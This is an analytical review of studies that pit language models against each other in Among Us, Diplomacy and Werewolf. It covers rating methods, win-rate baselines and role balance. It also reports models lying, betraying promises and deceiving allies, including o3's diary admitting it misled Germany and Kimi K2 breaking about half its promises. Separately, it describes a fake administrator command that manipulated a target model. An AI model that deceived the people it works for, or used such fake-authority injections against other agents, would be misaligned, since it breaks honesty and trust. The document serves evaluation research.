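#### How the sandbox rates models

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 2,054 games with 18 models that were popular in April 2025, filling the seven seats at random. On each turn, a model summarises what it remembers, writes a plan, and picks one action from a list. A meeting has three rounds of discussion before the vote. The paper describes impostors as having to outnumber the crew to win, but in the sample prompt equal numbers are enough, so it is unclear whether the two impostors must remove four of the five crewmates or only three.

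Each model has a deception rating for its games as an impostor and a detection rating for its games as a crewmate, both starting at 1500. An impostor's expected chance of winning depends on the gap between its own rating R and the average rating C of the crewmates in that game:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((C − R)/400))

After the game, the impostor's rating changes by 32 × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and E is the impostor's expected chance of winning. For example, an impostor rated 1600 has a 64% expected chance of beating a crew averaging 1500. It gains about 12 points if it wins and loses about 20 if it doesn't. Crewmates' detection ratings work the same way. To estimate the uncertainty in the ratings, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso recalculated them on 1,000 random resamples of the games.

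DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both reasoning models, had much higher deception ratings than the other models. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso name no leader in detection, and found that smaller models without reasoning training detected deception about as well as the strongest ones. They also found that deception ratings rose with release date while detection ratings did not, and conclude that frontier progress has improved models' ability to deceive more than their ability to detect deception.

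The rating method could produce some of this difference. An impostor has one partner and a crewmate has four, so one excellent crewmate changes the outcome less than one excellent impostor. Detection ratings would therefore bunch together even if models differed as much in catching liars as in lying. The detection rating also rises when the crew wins by finishing its tasks, and the deception rating rises when the impostors win by running out the clock.

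A smaller experiment avoids mixed teams by having one model play both impostors and one model play the whole crew. Over 400 games, Llama 3.3 70B won more often than Phi-4 as the impostors, and the much smaller Phi-4 won more often as the crew. This fits the claim, but the experiment compares only two models, and the crew could still win by completing tasks.

#### Misleading without lying

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso distinguish lying, which is intentionally saying something false, from deception, which is any statement or action meant to mislead. An impostor who pretends to fix the wiring deceives the crew without speaking. They had GPT-4o-mini score every turn of the 400 games for both lying and deception. Crewmates almost never lied. Impostors deceived constantly but sometimes told the truth, probably to earn trust they could exploit later.

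According to a later paper's summary, impostors in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* also relied more on vague and evasive statements than on outright lies. They may have done so partly because a witness cannot contradict a player who has made no definite claim. Habits from training, such as cautious wording, might also produce this pattern without any strategy.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso have no human results to compare with the models'. In their post on an earlier version, which had 810 games and 11 models, they guessed that people were still better than the models. Their 2025 conference slides still listed games between people and models as future work. A reader of the post objected that models have probably read a lot about Among Us, including that impostors lie, so the deception may come partly from memory. The reader suggested renaming the game, the roles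 and the act of killing. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso accept that models probably know the game, but argue that each situation still requires its own way of deceiving.

### Among Us in three dimensions

In text versions of Among Us, a model fakes a task by choosing that option from a menu. For *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues built MineAmongUs, a version of the game inside Minecraft. A model receives images from its character's viewpoint and writes short programs to move, do tasks or attack. Players can talk only in meetings, where each has at most three turns. Between meetings, an impostor can look innocent only through its behaviour, such as standing at a task or walking away from a body at the right moment.

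This proved too hard for the models at first. Impostors who had only a first-person view of nearby players killed nobody in ten trial games. GPT-4.1-mini's win rate as the impostors fell from 40% to 0%. Qwen3.6-27B's fell from 40% to 20%, and its one win came when time ran out. Crewmates failed in a similar way. Ahn and colleagues therefore gave every player a text description of the whole map with each player's last known position. The main results come from games with this aid, so they show how models mislead when they don't have to track everyone's position themselves.

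#### Which models won

In the main comparison, 12 models played 1,152 matches. Each model played the impostors against every model as the crew, including itself, so it played 96 matches in each role. Ahn and colleagues then analysed the three best and three worst impostors more closely, using another model to label every deceptive act. The labels included camouflage, which means imitating ordinary crewmate behaviour, and false claims, such as invented alibis and accusations.

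| Model | Win rate as impostors | Camouflage, share of deceptive acts | False claims, share of deceptive acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.8% | 39.7% | 29.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 66.7% | 25.3% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 65.6% | 38.4% | 33.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.9% | 14.5% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.5% | 25.8% | 43.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 36.5% | 29.2% | 34.7% |

With 96 matches each, the top three models are too close to rank but clearly ahead of the bottom three. Ahn and colleagues conclude that impostors can win in different ways, the two Gemini 3 models mainly through camouflage and Kimi K2.5 mainly through talk. The mix of tactics alone can't explain much of the difference in win rates, because Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-9B divide their deceptive acts almost identically, yet one wins nearly twice as often as the other.

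Models that did well as impostors also tended to do well as crewmates, with a correlation of 0.71 across all 12 models. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso had found that strong impostors were often ordinary crewmates. The difference may be because the 12 models are newer and one model filled the whole crew, so four random teammates no longer blurred its result. The role of tasks may matter more. In a separate set of 192 games, with either GPT-4.1-mini or Qwen3.6-27B in every seat, the crew won 105 times, 98 by finishing the tasks and only 7 by voting out the impostors. If the 12-model tournament went the same way, its crewmate win rates mostly measure how efficiently a model moves around the map and completes tasks.

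#### Acts against words

Ahn and colleagues sorted the impostors' behaviour into 23 kinds of deception, 11 by action and 12 by speech, after two of them had read 48 game logs by hand. In the 192 games, the actions most strongly correlated with winning were killing when no witness was near (0.43) and fleeing afterwards (0.41). Turning a target's own words against them had the highest correlation of any kind of speech, at 0.21. Inventing an alibi had almost no correlation with winning. Ahn and colleagues take this as evidence that action matters more than speech.

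The comparison favours action because impostors win mainly by killing. An impostor who kills more often will have more recorded kills, more escapes after them and more wins, whether or not it fooled anyone. Faking tasks is a fairer test of deception by action, because it kills nobody and serves only to mislead. The three best models faked tasks about 12.6 times per game, compared with 1.9 for the three worst. But across the 192 games, more faking went with very slightly fewer wins. Stronger models may therefore fake more tasks without that being the reason they win. Ahn and colleagues also warn that some of what they label deception could be competent play.

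The harness made a large difference here too. Ahn and colleagues kept the model the same but changed the crewmates' memory and planning settings. When every player used GPT-4.1-mini, the impostors' win rate fell from 60% to 25%. With Qwen3.6-27B, it rose from 44% to 52%. Each figure comes from 48 games, so the fall is too large to attribute to chance, but the rise could easily be luck.

### What sightings and secrecy add

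Avalon can show how well a model uses a secret without revealing it, because the good side can lose in two ways that are easy to count separately. Failed quests suggest poor deduction or cooperation, and a correct guess by the Assassin suggests that Merlin was too obvious. In Werewolf, the Seer's death is harder to interpret because the werewolves may have picked the Seer by luck. Avalon also remains playable without discussion, since quests and votes still supply information, whereas a silent Werewolf village hardly ever wins. Evaluators can therefore run Avalon with and without discussion and attribute the difference in results to talk. The evidence comes mainly from GPT-3.5, so it doesn't show whether a current model would make a good Merlin.

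Sightings and tasks in Among Us let a model mislead through its actions and let other players check its claims, neither of which Werewolf allows to the same extent. But they also let the crew win without judging anyone's honesty, and let the impostors win by being quick and well placed. In Werewolf, the village can win only through votes, so its win rate is a better guide to how well a group catches liars. To measure the same thing with Among Us, evaluators would need to report wins by vote separately from wins by tasks, as Ahn and colleagues did for their 192 games.

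## What happened when models played Diplomacy?

Meta's CICERO, an AI program built only to play Diplomacy, was outscoring people at the game in 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. General-purpose models followed in June 2025, when the company Every opened a Diplomacy league for them. Duffy and colleagues then turned the game into a benchmark that even small models can finish.

### CICERO, a program built for one game

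Programs can master chess or Go by playing against themselves, but Diplomacy players need allies, and a program that has played only against copies of itself doesn't learn what human allies expect. Meta's researchers had already seen this in no-press Diplomacy, where a program trained by self-play was superhuman in two-player versions but did badly in games with several people. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) therefore started from human play. They took a language model with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), small by today's standards, and trained it further on 12.9 million messages from about 40,000 games on the website webDiplomacy.

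CICERO's language model only writes its messages, and a separate planning program chooses its moves. The planner predicts what each player will do, given the board and the conversations so far, and picks CICERO's best moves in response. Bakhtin and colleagues call these moves, together with the moves CICERO will try to get its partner to make, an intent. The language model writes a message to match the intent. If the intent is to enter Bulgaria with the partner's support, the message might ask for that support. Filters then throw out messages that are nonsense, contradict the intent, or would hurt CICERO by revealing its plans. The planner recomputes the intent after every message CICERO sends or receives.

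To predict another player's moves, the planner assumes that the player wants to do well but also tends to act as people usually do. It looks for the set of probabilities p over the player's possible moves that gives the highest value of

U = V(p) − λ × D(p, h)

Here V(p) is how good those moves are for the player, given the others' likely moves, and h is how often a typical human would choose each move after the same conversation. D measures how far p departs from h. With a large λ, the planner predicts typical human behaviour, and with a small λ it predicts whatever serves the player best. Considering the player's interests also gives CICERO some protection against lies without a lie detector. If England offers a truce but would gain by breaking it, the prediction shifts towards an attack. In one example from Bakhtin and colleagues, England offers to withdraw if CICERO, as France, vacates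 Kiel and Holland. The planner rejects the deal because it would leave France too exposed.

CICERO played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. Its 82 opponents did not know they were playing against a program. CICERO's average score was 25.8%, nearly twice the 14.3% that an even split among seven players would give, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

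CICERO's messages were mostly honest by design, and Meta presented this honesty as one of its tactics. The language model based messages on the moves CICERO actually planned for the current turn, which made coordination easier but risked revealing an attack to its victim. CICERO could still break its word if the planner chose different moves after a message was sent. Bakhtin and colleagues note that CICERO's diplomacy was limited because the planner considered only how messages affected the current turn's moves, not how they might affect a relationship over a whole game.

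### Did CICERO win by talking?

The league results don't show how much CICERO's negotiating contributed, as opposed to its tactics. Bakhtin and colleagues did show that their design improved the messages. Diplomacy experts judged 87% of them consistent with the state of the game, compared with 62% of messages from a language model that was given neither the board nor an intent. But messages that fit the game may have no effect on who wins.

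In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of messages by running 180 games between copies of CICERO, in which only three of the seven players could send them. The three wrote freely in 60 games, sent only messages about moves in another 60, and sent random lines from old human games in the remaining 60. Sending only messages about moves gave the best result, but it added just 0.2 supply centres compared with random lines (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres.

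This is good evidence that CICERO doesn't need to talk to copies of itself. But those copies already predict each other's moves well, so their messages add little information. People are harder to predict, and a proposal from CICERO might change what they do. Wongkamjan and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with human players.

In 24 other games, two to four people played against CICERO, which took the remaining seats and won 20 of the games. That overstates its advantage, because CICERO filled 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if every seat had an equal chance. Comparing the number of supply centres each country held at the end is fairer, and by that measure CICERO did better than people with all seven countries. The gap was large for Austria (7.9 centres against 1.0) and Turkey (6.9 against 1.1), but small for Italy (4.1 against 3.9).

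To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked people to enter their planned moves before each negotiation. They counted a suggested move as successful if the recipient's final orders included it and the original plan had not. People and CICERO each made suggestions in about 8% of their messages. These succeeded 21.1% of the time when people sent them to other people, 10.9% when CICERO sent them to people, and 8.6% when people sent them to CICERO.

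Players marked 14.4% of CICERO's messages as probable lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. However, a program that compared messages with orders found more broken commitments among people. Only about half of the cases it flagged were real, so the difference in honesty is uncertain. Players were also poor at detecting lies, catching only five in 2,276 messages between people.

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that CICERO wins by strategy and has not mastered communication. The claim about strategy is well supported. The claim about communication is probably right too, but the human players in their study knew that some players were programs and by the end could usually tell which ones. Distrust of programs in general may therefore explain some of CICERO's poor persuasion. Players in the 2022 league were not warned that they might face a program, but nobody measured persuasion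 there.

### Every's league

Every had 18 general-purpose models play Diplomacy with no special training for the game. Four came from OpenAI, three each from Anthropic and Google, and the rest from DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI, Meta, Mistral and the maker of DeepHermes. Seven models played in each game. The published rules mention only an outright win as a way for a game to end, and Every (2025) says that some games ran for up to 36 hours. According to *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work* (Duffy, 2025), 50,000 people watched the games live.

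The number of games is less clear. Every's newsletter mentions "dozens", while Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy* gives 15, which may cover only part of the league. Fifteen games would have 105 seats, or about six games per model on average.

Firstpost reports that OpenAI's o3 was the overwhelming winner, that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won one game, and that DeepSeek R1 came close more than once. Almost no other results include a count, and even o3's number of wins is missing. Each model played so few games that the results can support the claim that o3 was stronger than most of the others, but hardly a ranking of all 18. o3's results also depend on which countries it drew, since some are much easier to win with.

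Every mostly published stories from single games. In the best known, Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to winning as Germany. o3 organized a coalition to stop it but secretly kept Germany from being wiped out, then turned on its partners and won at the last moment. Every doesn't explain why o3 protected Germany, but the move makes sense in Diplomacy. If Germany had collapsed early, another member of the coalition could have taken its centres and become the new favourite.

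Firstpost describes what may be the same game. Anthropic's Claude was initially allied with Gemini, but o3 persuaded it to switch sides with the prospect of a four-way draw, then eliminated it and won. In another case, o3 wrote in its private diary that it had deliberately misled Germany and was ready to exploit Germany's collapse. The entry is better evidence of deception than the moves alone, because a player who breaks a promise may have changed its plans, as CICERO did.

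According to Every, the Claude models preferred peace even when that meant certain defeat. The makers' launch post says that Claude 4 Opus refused to betray anyone, even when it was losing. Neither gives a count of betrayals offered and refused, but one measurement from later experiments by Duffy and colleagues is consistent with these accounts. They had each model rate its relations with the other powers, from enemy to ally. As they captured more centres, the models, except for Claude Opus 4, rated the other powers as increasingly hostile. This doesn't show that Claude Opus 4 kept its promises, but a player that doesn't come to see its neighbours as enemies has less reason to attack them.

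DeepSeek R1 was the most theatrical player. It opened one game with the threat "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight", and Every says that its personality changed with the country it was playing. R1 may have been imitating its idea of a Russian or French statesman, or it may have been responding to each country's position and neighbours on the board. Swapping the countries' names while keeping their positions would separate the two explanations. Duffy and colleagues measured how aggressive the messages from four other models were, but only when those models played France.

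### Putting the board into words

Every's games used large models, many of them expensive to run. Duffy and colleagues wanted a harness that would let a 24-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a good home computer, finish a game without extra training. Their paper appeared at the AI conference AAAI 2026 and covers models from 2025.

A Diplomacy map is hard to describe in text because play depends on which places border each other. For an Italian army in Venice, for example, the harness lists the neighbouring territories (Tyrolia and Trieste), the Austrian fleet in Trieste, and the route to the nearest centres that Italy doesn't own. The routes follow the movement rules for each kind of unit, so an army's route never crosses the sea.

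The model also sees its own goals, its ratings of the other powers, the orders of earlier turns and a private diary. After each negotiation it writes a summary, because it won't see the full conversation when it chooses its orders. The prompt for this summary asks which moves the model has agreed to and "whether you intend to fulfil them". Scheming and betrayal did emerge without special training, as Duffy and colleagues say, but the prompt reminds every model on every turn that it may break its word.

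With this help, 24-billion-parameter models finished whole games for about $1 each. Rating one model over 20 games cost from $15 for Mistral Small to $250 for o3.

### A score for games that nobody wins

Many games end without a winner by the time an evaluator has to stop paying for them. Duffy and colleagues stopped at 1925 and gave each game a score:

Game Score = last year alive + supply centres + (1925 − year of victory, if the model won)

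The published scores only make sense if the last year alive is counted from 1900, so that surviving to the end is worth 25 points. If so, the same results look very different when measured by score rather than by number of wins.

| Result for the model | Counting wins | Game Score |
|---|---|---|
| Wins in 1915 with 18 centres | 1 | 53 |
| Wins in 1925 with 18 centres | 1 | 43 |
| Survives to 1925 with 17 centres | 0 | 42 |
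| Survives to 1925 with 5 centres | 0 | 30 |
| Loses its last centre in 1912 | 0 | 12 |

Counting only wins rewards risk, because a player that survives for 25 years without winning gets the same zero as one that collapsed in 1905. A player with five centres and little hope of reaching 18 therefore has nothing to lose by gambling. Game Score rewards staying alive, growing and winning early. Suppose a model could either stay safe on five centres or launch an attack with equal chances of winning in 1920 and being eliminated in 1912. The attack is clearly better if only wins count, but both plans average 30 points by Game Score.

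A score like this uses more of the information in each game, which helps when games are expensive, and it gives a cautious or peaceful model credit that Every's league could not. But the prompt for orders tells the models that only controlling 18 centres will do, so a model that follows its instructions and gambles may lose points for doing so. CICERO's league also compromised. If a game reached its turn limit without an outright winner, scores depended on how many centres each player held.

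Duffy and colleagues had each model play France against six opponents, all run by Devstral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. They compared each model's score with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers.

| Model | Game Score | Chatbot Arena rating |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 | 1451 |
| Kimi K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 | 1420 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 | 1409 |
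| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 | 1396 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 | 1330 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 | 1316 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 | 1397 |
| Command A | 32.8 ± 1.3 | 1345 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 32.3 ± 1.1 | 1319 |
| Qwen3-30B | 31.6 ± 1.3 | 1329 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 | 1349 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 | 1340 |

The top six models are too close to separate, but all of them are clearly ahead of the bottom five. The benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena ratings is 0.65. Duffy and colleagues take this as a sign that the benchmark ranks models sensibly, though Llama 3.3 70B came sixth despite having the lowest Arena rating of the twelve.

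Duffy and colleagues also had o3 and Kimi K2 play France without any messages. o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points in these games, but by only 0.65 points when the players could talk. In the games with messages, the other powers stayed friendly to o3 even as it grew, so the researchers suggest that its good relations made it reluctant to take its allies' territory. They may be right, but the two gaps differ by about 2.5 points, which is no larger than the margins of error on the scores, and the difference might disappear with more games. If it is real, it is awkward for a benchmark of negotiation, because letting the players talk hid the better player's advantage.

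### Replaying one moment many times

Comparing two prompts over whole games is slow and noisy, since one lucky early alliance can decide the rest of the game. Duffy and colleagues therefore saved a position from a game and replayed one phase of it between 30 and 120 times, changing only the thing they wanted to test. This method, which they call Critical State Analysis, uses about one eightieth of the text that the same number of full games would need, and 120 replays cost less than $10. The replays show whether a model's orders improved in that phase, but not whether the improvement helps it win later in the game.

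In the first tests, Devstral Small played every country and often gave orders that the rules do not allow. Three changes to the prompt helped: repeating the possible moves in a short list, explaining support orders with 12 examples, and leaving out orders from earlier turns, which the model tended to copy. Using all three worked best. Oddly, the explanation of support orders mainly improved ordinary moves.

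Other tests examined whether prompts could make models play less passively. With the first prompts, Mistral Small ordered its units to hold their position 58.9% of the time, although a power can't grow without moving. Three increasingly aggressive prompts cut this to 45.8%, 40.8% and 24.1%. The last one told the model that holds meant a 0% win rate and that its units were conquistadors. A similar prompt raised Devstral Small's wins as France from three games in ten to nine in ten.

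For the benchmark, Duffy and colleagues returned to simpler prompts to see how each model naturally plays. These prompts still tell the model to expand aggressively and avoid passive holds, yet small models held more than half the time. Part of the gap between small and large models in the table may therefore reflect boldness, which a few sentences in the prompt can change.

#### Persuading six enemies

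Persuasion was harder to test in full games because a model's relations with other powers depend on everything that has happened before. Duffy and colleagues set up a position in the game year 1920 in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy. The model playing Turkey had one negotiation phase to improve these relations, using a method the researchers chose. DeepSeek R1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played Turkey, with 20 trials of each method, and Mistral Small played all the other powers. An attempt succeeded if another power stopped rating Turkey as an enemy.

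Appeals to reason, fairness and empathy achieved almost nothing. Lies succeeded 11% of the time, and sincere apologies also worked much better than the three appeals. The sixth method was a fake command from an administrator, telling the recipient to obey Turkey and answer "Yes, my liege". It worked 31% of the time and improved relations more than twice as much as the best ordinary method. GPT-4.1 mini could hardly persuade anyone without it.

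Duffy and colleagues find it concerning that models are so open to manipulation by other models, but they note that they tested only one target. They also counted an attempt as a success if Mistral Small wrote down a better rating for Turkey, without checking whether it then stopped attacking. A small model that repeats a polite phrase on command may be following the last instruction it saw, which is a different weakness from being persuaded by an argument.

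#### Promises

In their last set of experiments, Duffy and colleagues had four models play eight games each, again as France, and counted broken promises. One copy of GPT-4o picked out promises in the messages, and another compared them with the orders that followed.

| Kind of promise | Qwen3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi K2 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 34.1% | 18.9% | 49.3% | 28.7% |
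| Neutrality | 25.3% | 10.4% | 29.9% | 23.2% |
| Joint attack | 62.3% | 59.8% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| Support | 74.4% | 65.8% | 71.8% | 76.0% |

The figures are the percentage of each kind of promise that the model broke. Overall, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51.2%. Kimi K2 made far more promises of joint attacks, which every model breaks often, but this explains little of the gap, since Kimi K2 would still have broken about 48% with Gemini's mix of promises.

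Some of the broken promises in the table must be failures of competence, although Duffy and colleagues interpret the pattern as strategy, with models keeping promises that restrict them little and breaking those that would limit their freedom. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, which weaker models often do. To keep a promise of support, it has to write a valid support order for another player's unit. This is difficult, and according to the harness's prompt, its list of possible orders leaves these out. The judge also counted loose phrases such as "we should" as commitments. In a check on 50 messages, three judges agreed 84% of the time, but all three were GPT-4o with different settings, so they may have made the same mistakes.

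Wongkamjan and colleagues found that CICERO broke a commitment in under 1% of its messages to people. That figure can't be compared with the models' percentages, because most messages contain no commitment. The results don't show that the models were lying or that CICERO was more honest.

Two games in the paper's appendix give examples of broken promises. In one, Kimi K2, as France, demanded that Italy pull back two armies or face war. Italy, played by Devstral Small, complied, and France invaded it less than two years later. In the other, Kimi K2 played Turkey and gave up Constantinople to o3's Russia in return for a ceasefire. Russia kept attacking, and by the time Turkey was about to lose its last unit, Kimi K2 was giving Russia intelligence about Italy. Duffy and colleagues suggest that Kimi K2 judges how strong its opponents are and bullies or submits accordingly. Two selected games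 can't establish that, partly because Kimi K2 played a different country in each, and France in 1906 was much stronger than Turkey in 1903.

### Predicting the game instead of playing it

*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) uses Diplomacy to test prediction, without having models compete. The model receives the current board and a set of orders and has to write out the board after the turn. In one task the input includes all seven players' orders, so the new board follows from the rules. In the other it includes only one player's orders, and the model has to predict what the other six will do.

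Every result from the 2025 games reflects these two abilities and a third, negotiation. A model that loses as France may have misread the map, misjudged its neighbours or failed to win them over. Comparing a model's scores on the two prediction tasks with its results in full-press games would help show which of these happened.

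## How much do role, seat and luck decide?

A model may lose at Diplomacy because it drew a difficult country, or at Werewolf because the rules favour the other side. Speaking order may also matter, and one lucky guess decides some games. A raw win rate mixes these effects with skill. Simple arithmetic shows how large they are and how many games it takes to average them out.

### A village that votes at random

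A simplified game of Werewolf has eight players, two of them werewolves, and no Seer or Doctor. The werewolves kill a villager on the first night, and the seven survivors then exile somebody at random. Killing and exile alternate until both werewolves are gone or there are as many werewolves as villagers. Votes can therefore take place with seven, five and three players.

When three players remain and one is a werewolf, a village that votes at random has a one in three chance of exiling the werewolf and winning. If it exiles a villager, the werewolf wins because only one villager is left. With five players and one werewolf, a random vote wins the game immediately one time in five, and otherwise the game continues to the three-player vote. With five players and two werewolves, exiling a villager loses the game, while exiling a werewolf leads to the three-player vote.

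| Players at the vote | Werewolves among them | Village's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/3 = 7/15 |
| 5 | 2 | 2/5 × 1/3 = 2/15 |
| 7 | 2 | 2/7 × 7/15 + 5/7 × 2/15 = 8/35 |

So a village with no information wins 8 games in 35, or about 23%, and the werewolves win the other 77% without having to fool anyone. The general formulas in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game* (Migdał, 2010) and *Optimal Strategy in Werewolf Game* (Wang, 2024) give the same result for this line-up.

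In a game without special roles, neither side can force a better result than random voting gives. If the villagers had a better way of voting, Migdał argues, the werewolves could imitate it and nobody could tell them apart. Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) make the same argument in *Mafia*. The villagers can stop the werewolves from doing better by agreeing on a lottery. Everyone names a number at the same moment, the players divide the total by the number of people alive, and the remainder determines who is eliminated. The villagers all vote for that person, and because they outnumber the werewolves, the werewolves' votes make no difference.

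The argument assumes that nobody gives themselves away, but language models do. In Foaster's tournament, one werewolf revealed whom the Witch had saved. So a village that wins more than 23% of its games is benefiting from its special roles, its own reasoning or the werewolves' mistakes. Ignorance alone also doesn't explain why silent villages won only 1.2% of the games that Bailis and colleagues simulated, where an exile needed a majority.

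A Seer changes the odds a great deal. Without one, according to Migdał, the two sides are evenly matched when the number of werewolves is proportional to the square root of the number of players, so relatively few werewolves are enough for an even match in a large game. With a Seer, according to Wang's summary of Braverman and colleagues, the sides are evenly matched when werewolves are a fixed proportion of the players, whatever the size of the game.

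#### Small changes to the rules

The baseline is very sensitive to the number of voters. If a Doctor saves the first night's victim, eight players vote on the first day instead of seven, and the chance that a randomly voting village wins falls from 23% to 16% (5/32). The village still has three votes, now with eight, six and four players, and each is less likely to eliminate a werewolf. A second save would give the village an extra vote. Migdał found the same pattern in games with one mafia member, who wins 37.5% of games with four players and 40.6% with nine.

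The rule for when the game ends matters even more. The 16% applies if the werewolves win as soon as they equal the villagers in number, as in Kaggle's rules. Migdał lets the game continue at equal numbers and exiles a random player, which raises the village's win rate with eight voters to 45% (29/64). Wang points out that werewolves who equal the villagers in number can do better by all voting for one villager and forcing a tie, which lowers the village's win rate to 39%. With seven voters, the two sides are never equal when they vote, so the 23% doesn't change.

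Evaluators don't always make this rule clear. Foaster describes the werewolves' goal in one place as outnumbering the villagers and in another as equalling them. One game it quotes continued with two players on each side, so the werewolves seem to have needed to outnumber the villagers.

### Kaggle's attempt to balance the game

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had the opposite problem, because the village won too often under the usual rules with a Seer and a Doctor. They tested four sets of rules over 500 games each, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview playing all eight seats.

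| Rule set | First speaker and first voter | Tied vote | Doctor may protect itself | Doctor may protect the same player twice in a row | Village wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Random | Random player goes | Yes | Yes | 73.4% |
| No self-protection | Random | Random player goes | No | Yes | 72.4% |
| Fixed order | Always the same | Nobody goes | No | Yes | 60.6% |
| Balanced | Rotates | Nobody goes | No | No | 56.7% |

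Each figure has a margin of error of about four points. All are far above the 23% baseline, so the special roles and the debate help this model's villages much more than they help its werewolves.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute the village's advantage to a simple plan. The Seer announces its role immediately, and the Doctor protects the Seer every night. The werewolves then cannot kill the Seer, who learns another player's role each night and tells the village. Their remaining options are to find and kill the Doctor or to persuade the village that the Seer is lying.

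This plan fails because the Doctor cannot protect the same player twice in a row. If the Seer comes forward on the first day, the Doctor can protect the Seer on the second night but not on the third, when the werewolves can attack knowing that the Seer is unguarded. The village therefore hears the results of only two investigations, unless the Seer waits before coming forward.

The ban on self-protection stops a Doctor from keeping itself alive, and the rotation gives everyone a turn at speaking and voting first. Under the new tie rule, a tied vote exiles nobody, which usually helps the werewolves because they kill again that night anyway. If a village that votes at random fails to exile anyone on the first day, its chance of winning drops from 23% to 8%.

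The experiment doesn't show that the Seer's plan caused the imbalance. The village's win rate fell most, by 12 points, when the researchers changed the tie rule and the speaking order but still let the Doctor protect the Seer every night. In the last step, they banned repeated protection and added the rotation, and the win rate fell by only four points, which could be chance. To learn what each rule does, the researchers would have to change one at a time.

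Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also used a single model as a stand-in for balanced play. If Gemini 3 Pro Preview is better at solving the puzzle than at lying, its villages will win often under almost any rules, and the balanced version might be unfair to the village when played by a model with the opposite strengths. They accept that the win rates depend on the model, but consider the comparison between rule sets reliable. This is reasonable for a 12-point fall, but less certain for the final figure of 56.7%, which a different model could easily move below 50%.

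### Unequal shares of the roles

If one side wins more often, a model's win rate depends on how often it played for that side. Suppose the village wins 70% of games and two models are equally skilled, but model A is a werewolf in 60% of its games and model B in 40%. We would expect model A to win 46% of its games and model B to win 54%.

A's win rate = 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 70% = 46%

B's win rate = 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 70% = 54%

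The two models play equally well, but B looks clearly better. The 8-point gap is the difference in their shares of werewolf games (20 points) multiplied by the village's lead over the werewolves (40 points). With better-balanced rules, such as Kaggle's final version, where the village won 56.7% of games, the same difference in roles would produce a gap of only 2.7 points.

Luck with roles also matters less as the number of games grows. In an eight-player game with two werewolves, each player has a one-in-four chance of being a werewolf. After two models have played ten games each, the shares of games they played as werewolves will differ by 20 percentage points or more over 40% of the time. After 60 games each, such a difference is rare. In Kaggle's tournament, where each model filled about 31,500 seats, the shares should differ by only a fraction of a percentage point. Foaster avoided the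 problem by having each model play the werewolves in exactly half of its games.

#### Secret Mafia

Many different systems played Secret Mafia in MindGames, a competition at the AI conference NeurIPS in 2025. The game has six players: two mafia members, a Doctor, a Detective (who does the Seer's job) and two ordinary villagers. *MINDGAMES* (2026), the paper by the organisers and participants, compares each system's win rate in each role with the average of its win rates in the four roles.

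Systems consistently did better than their average as the mafia, and usually did worse as the Detective, the Doctor or a villager. In Codenames, a word game between two teams of two that was also part of the competition, no role had a clear advantage. The organisers conclude that the mafia role is inherently stronger, and recommend that future evaluators publish a separate win rate for each role.

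In a six-player game with two mafia and a kill on the first night, five players remain for the first vote, including both mafia. A village that votes at random then wins 2/15 of games, or 13%, and the mafia wins the other 87%. One team reported raising its win rate as a villager from 16% to 60%, while its win rate as mafia was between 88% and 96%. Its villagers therefore started close to the result of random voting and improved well beyond it, whereas its mafia's record may owe little to skill at deception. The random-voting baseline leaves out the Doctor and the Detective, who should make the mafia's task harder, so the mafia players may have done somewhat better than the comparison suggests.

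The village has the advantage in the Kaggle results, but the mafia has it in the MindGames results. Game size explains some of the difference, because MindGames has two mafia members among six players and Kaggle has two among eight. The players also differ. Many MindGames entrants used small models, and about half of the final-round games contained an invalid move, so villagers often failed to use the information they had. A claim that Werewolf favours one side is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the rules and the players.

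### Seats and countries

In a debate, early speakers can set the agenda and late speakers can respond to everyone. In Bailis and colleagues' tournament, the early speeches had the most influence. Going late is more useful in a vote, if players can see the earlier votes. A werewolf who votes last and can no longer save its partner can join the majority against the partner and look like a loyal villager.

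Evaluators have mostly tried to remove the effect of speaking and voting order instead of measuring it. Kaggle rotates the first speaker and first voter, but its rule experiment changed the order and other rules together, so it gives little evidence about order alone. Voting order probably matters less than speaking order. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that capable models tend to agree on a target during the debate and then vote with the group, even when they privately suspect someone else.

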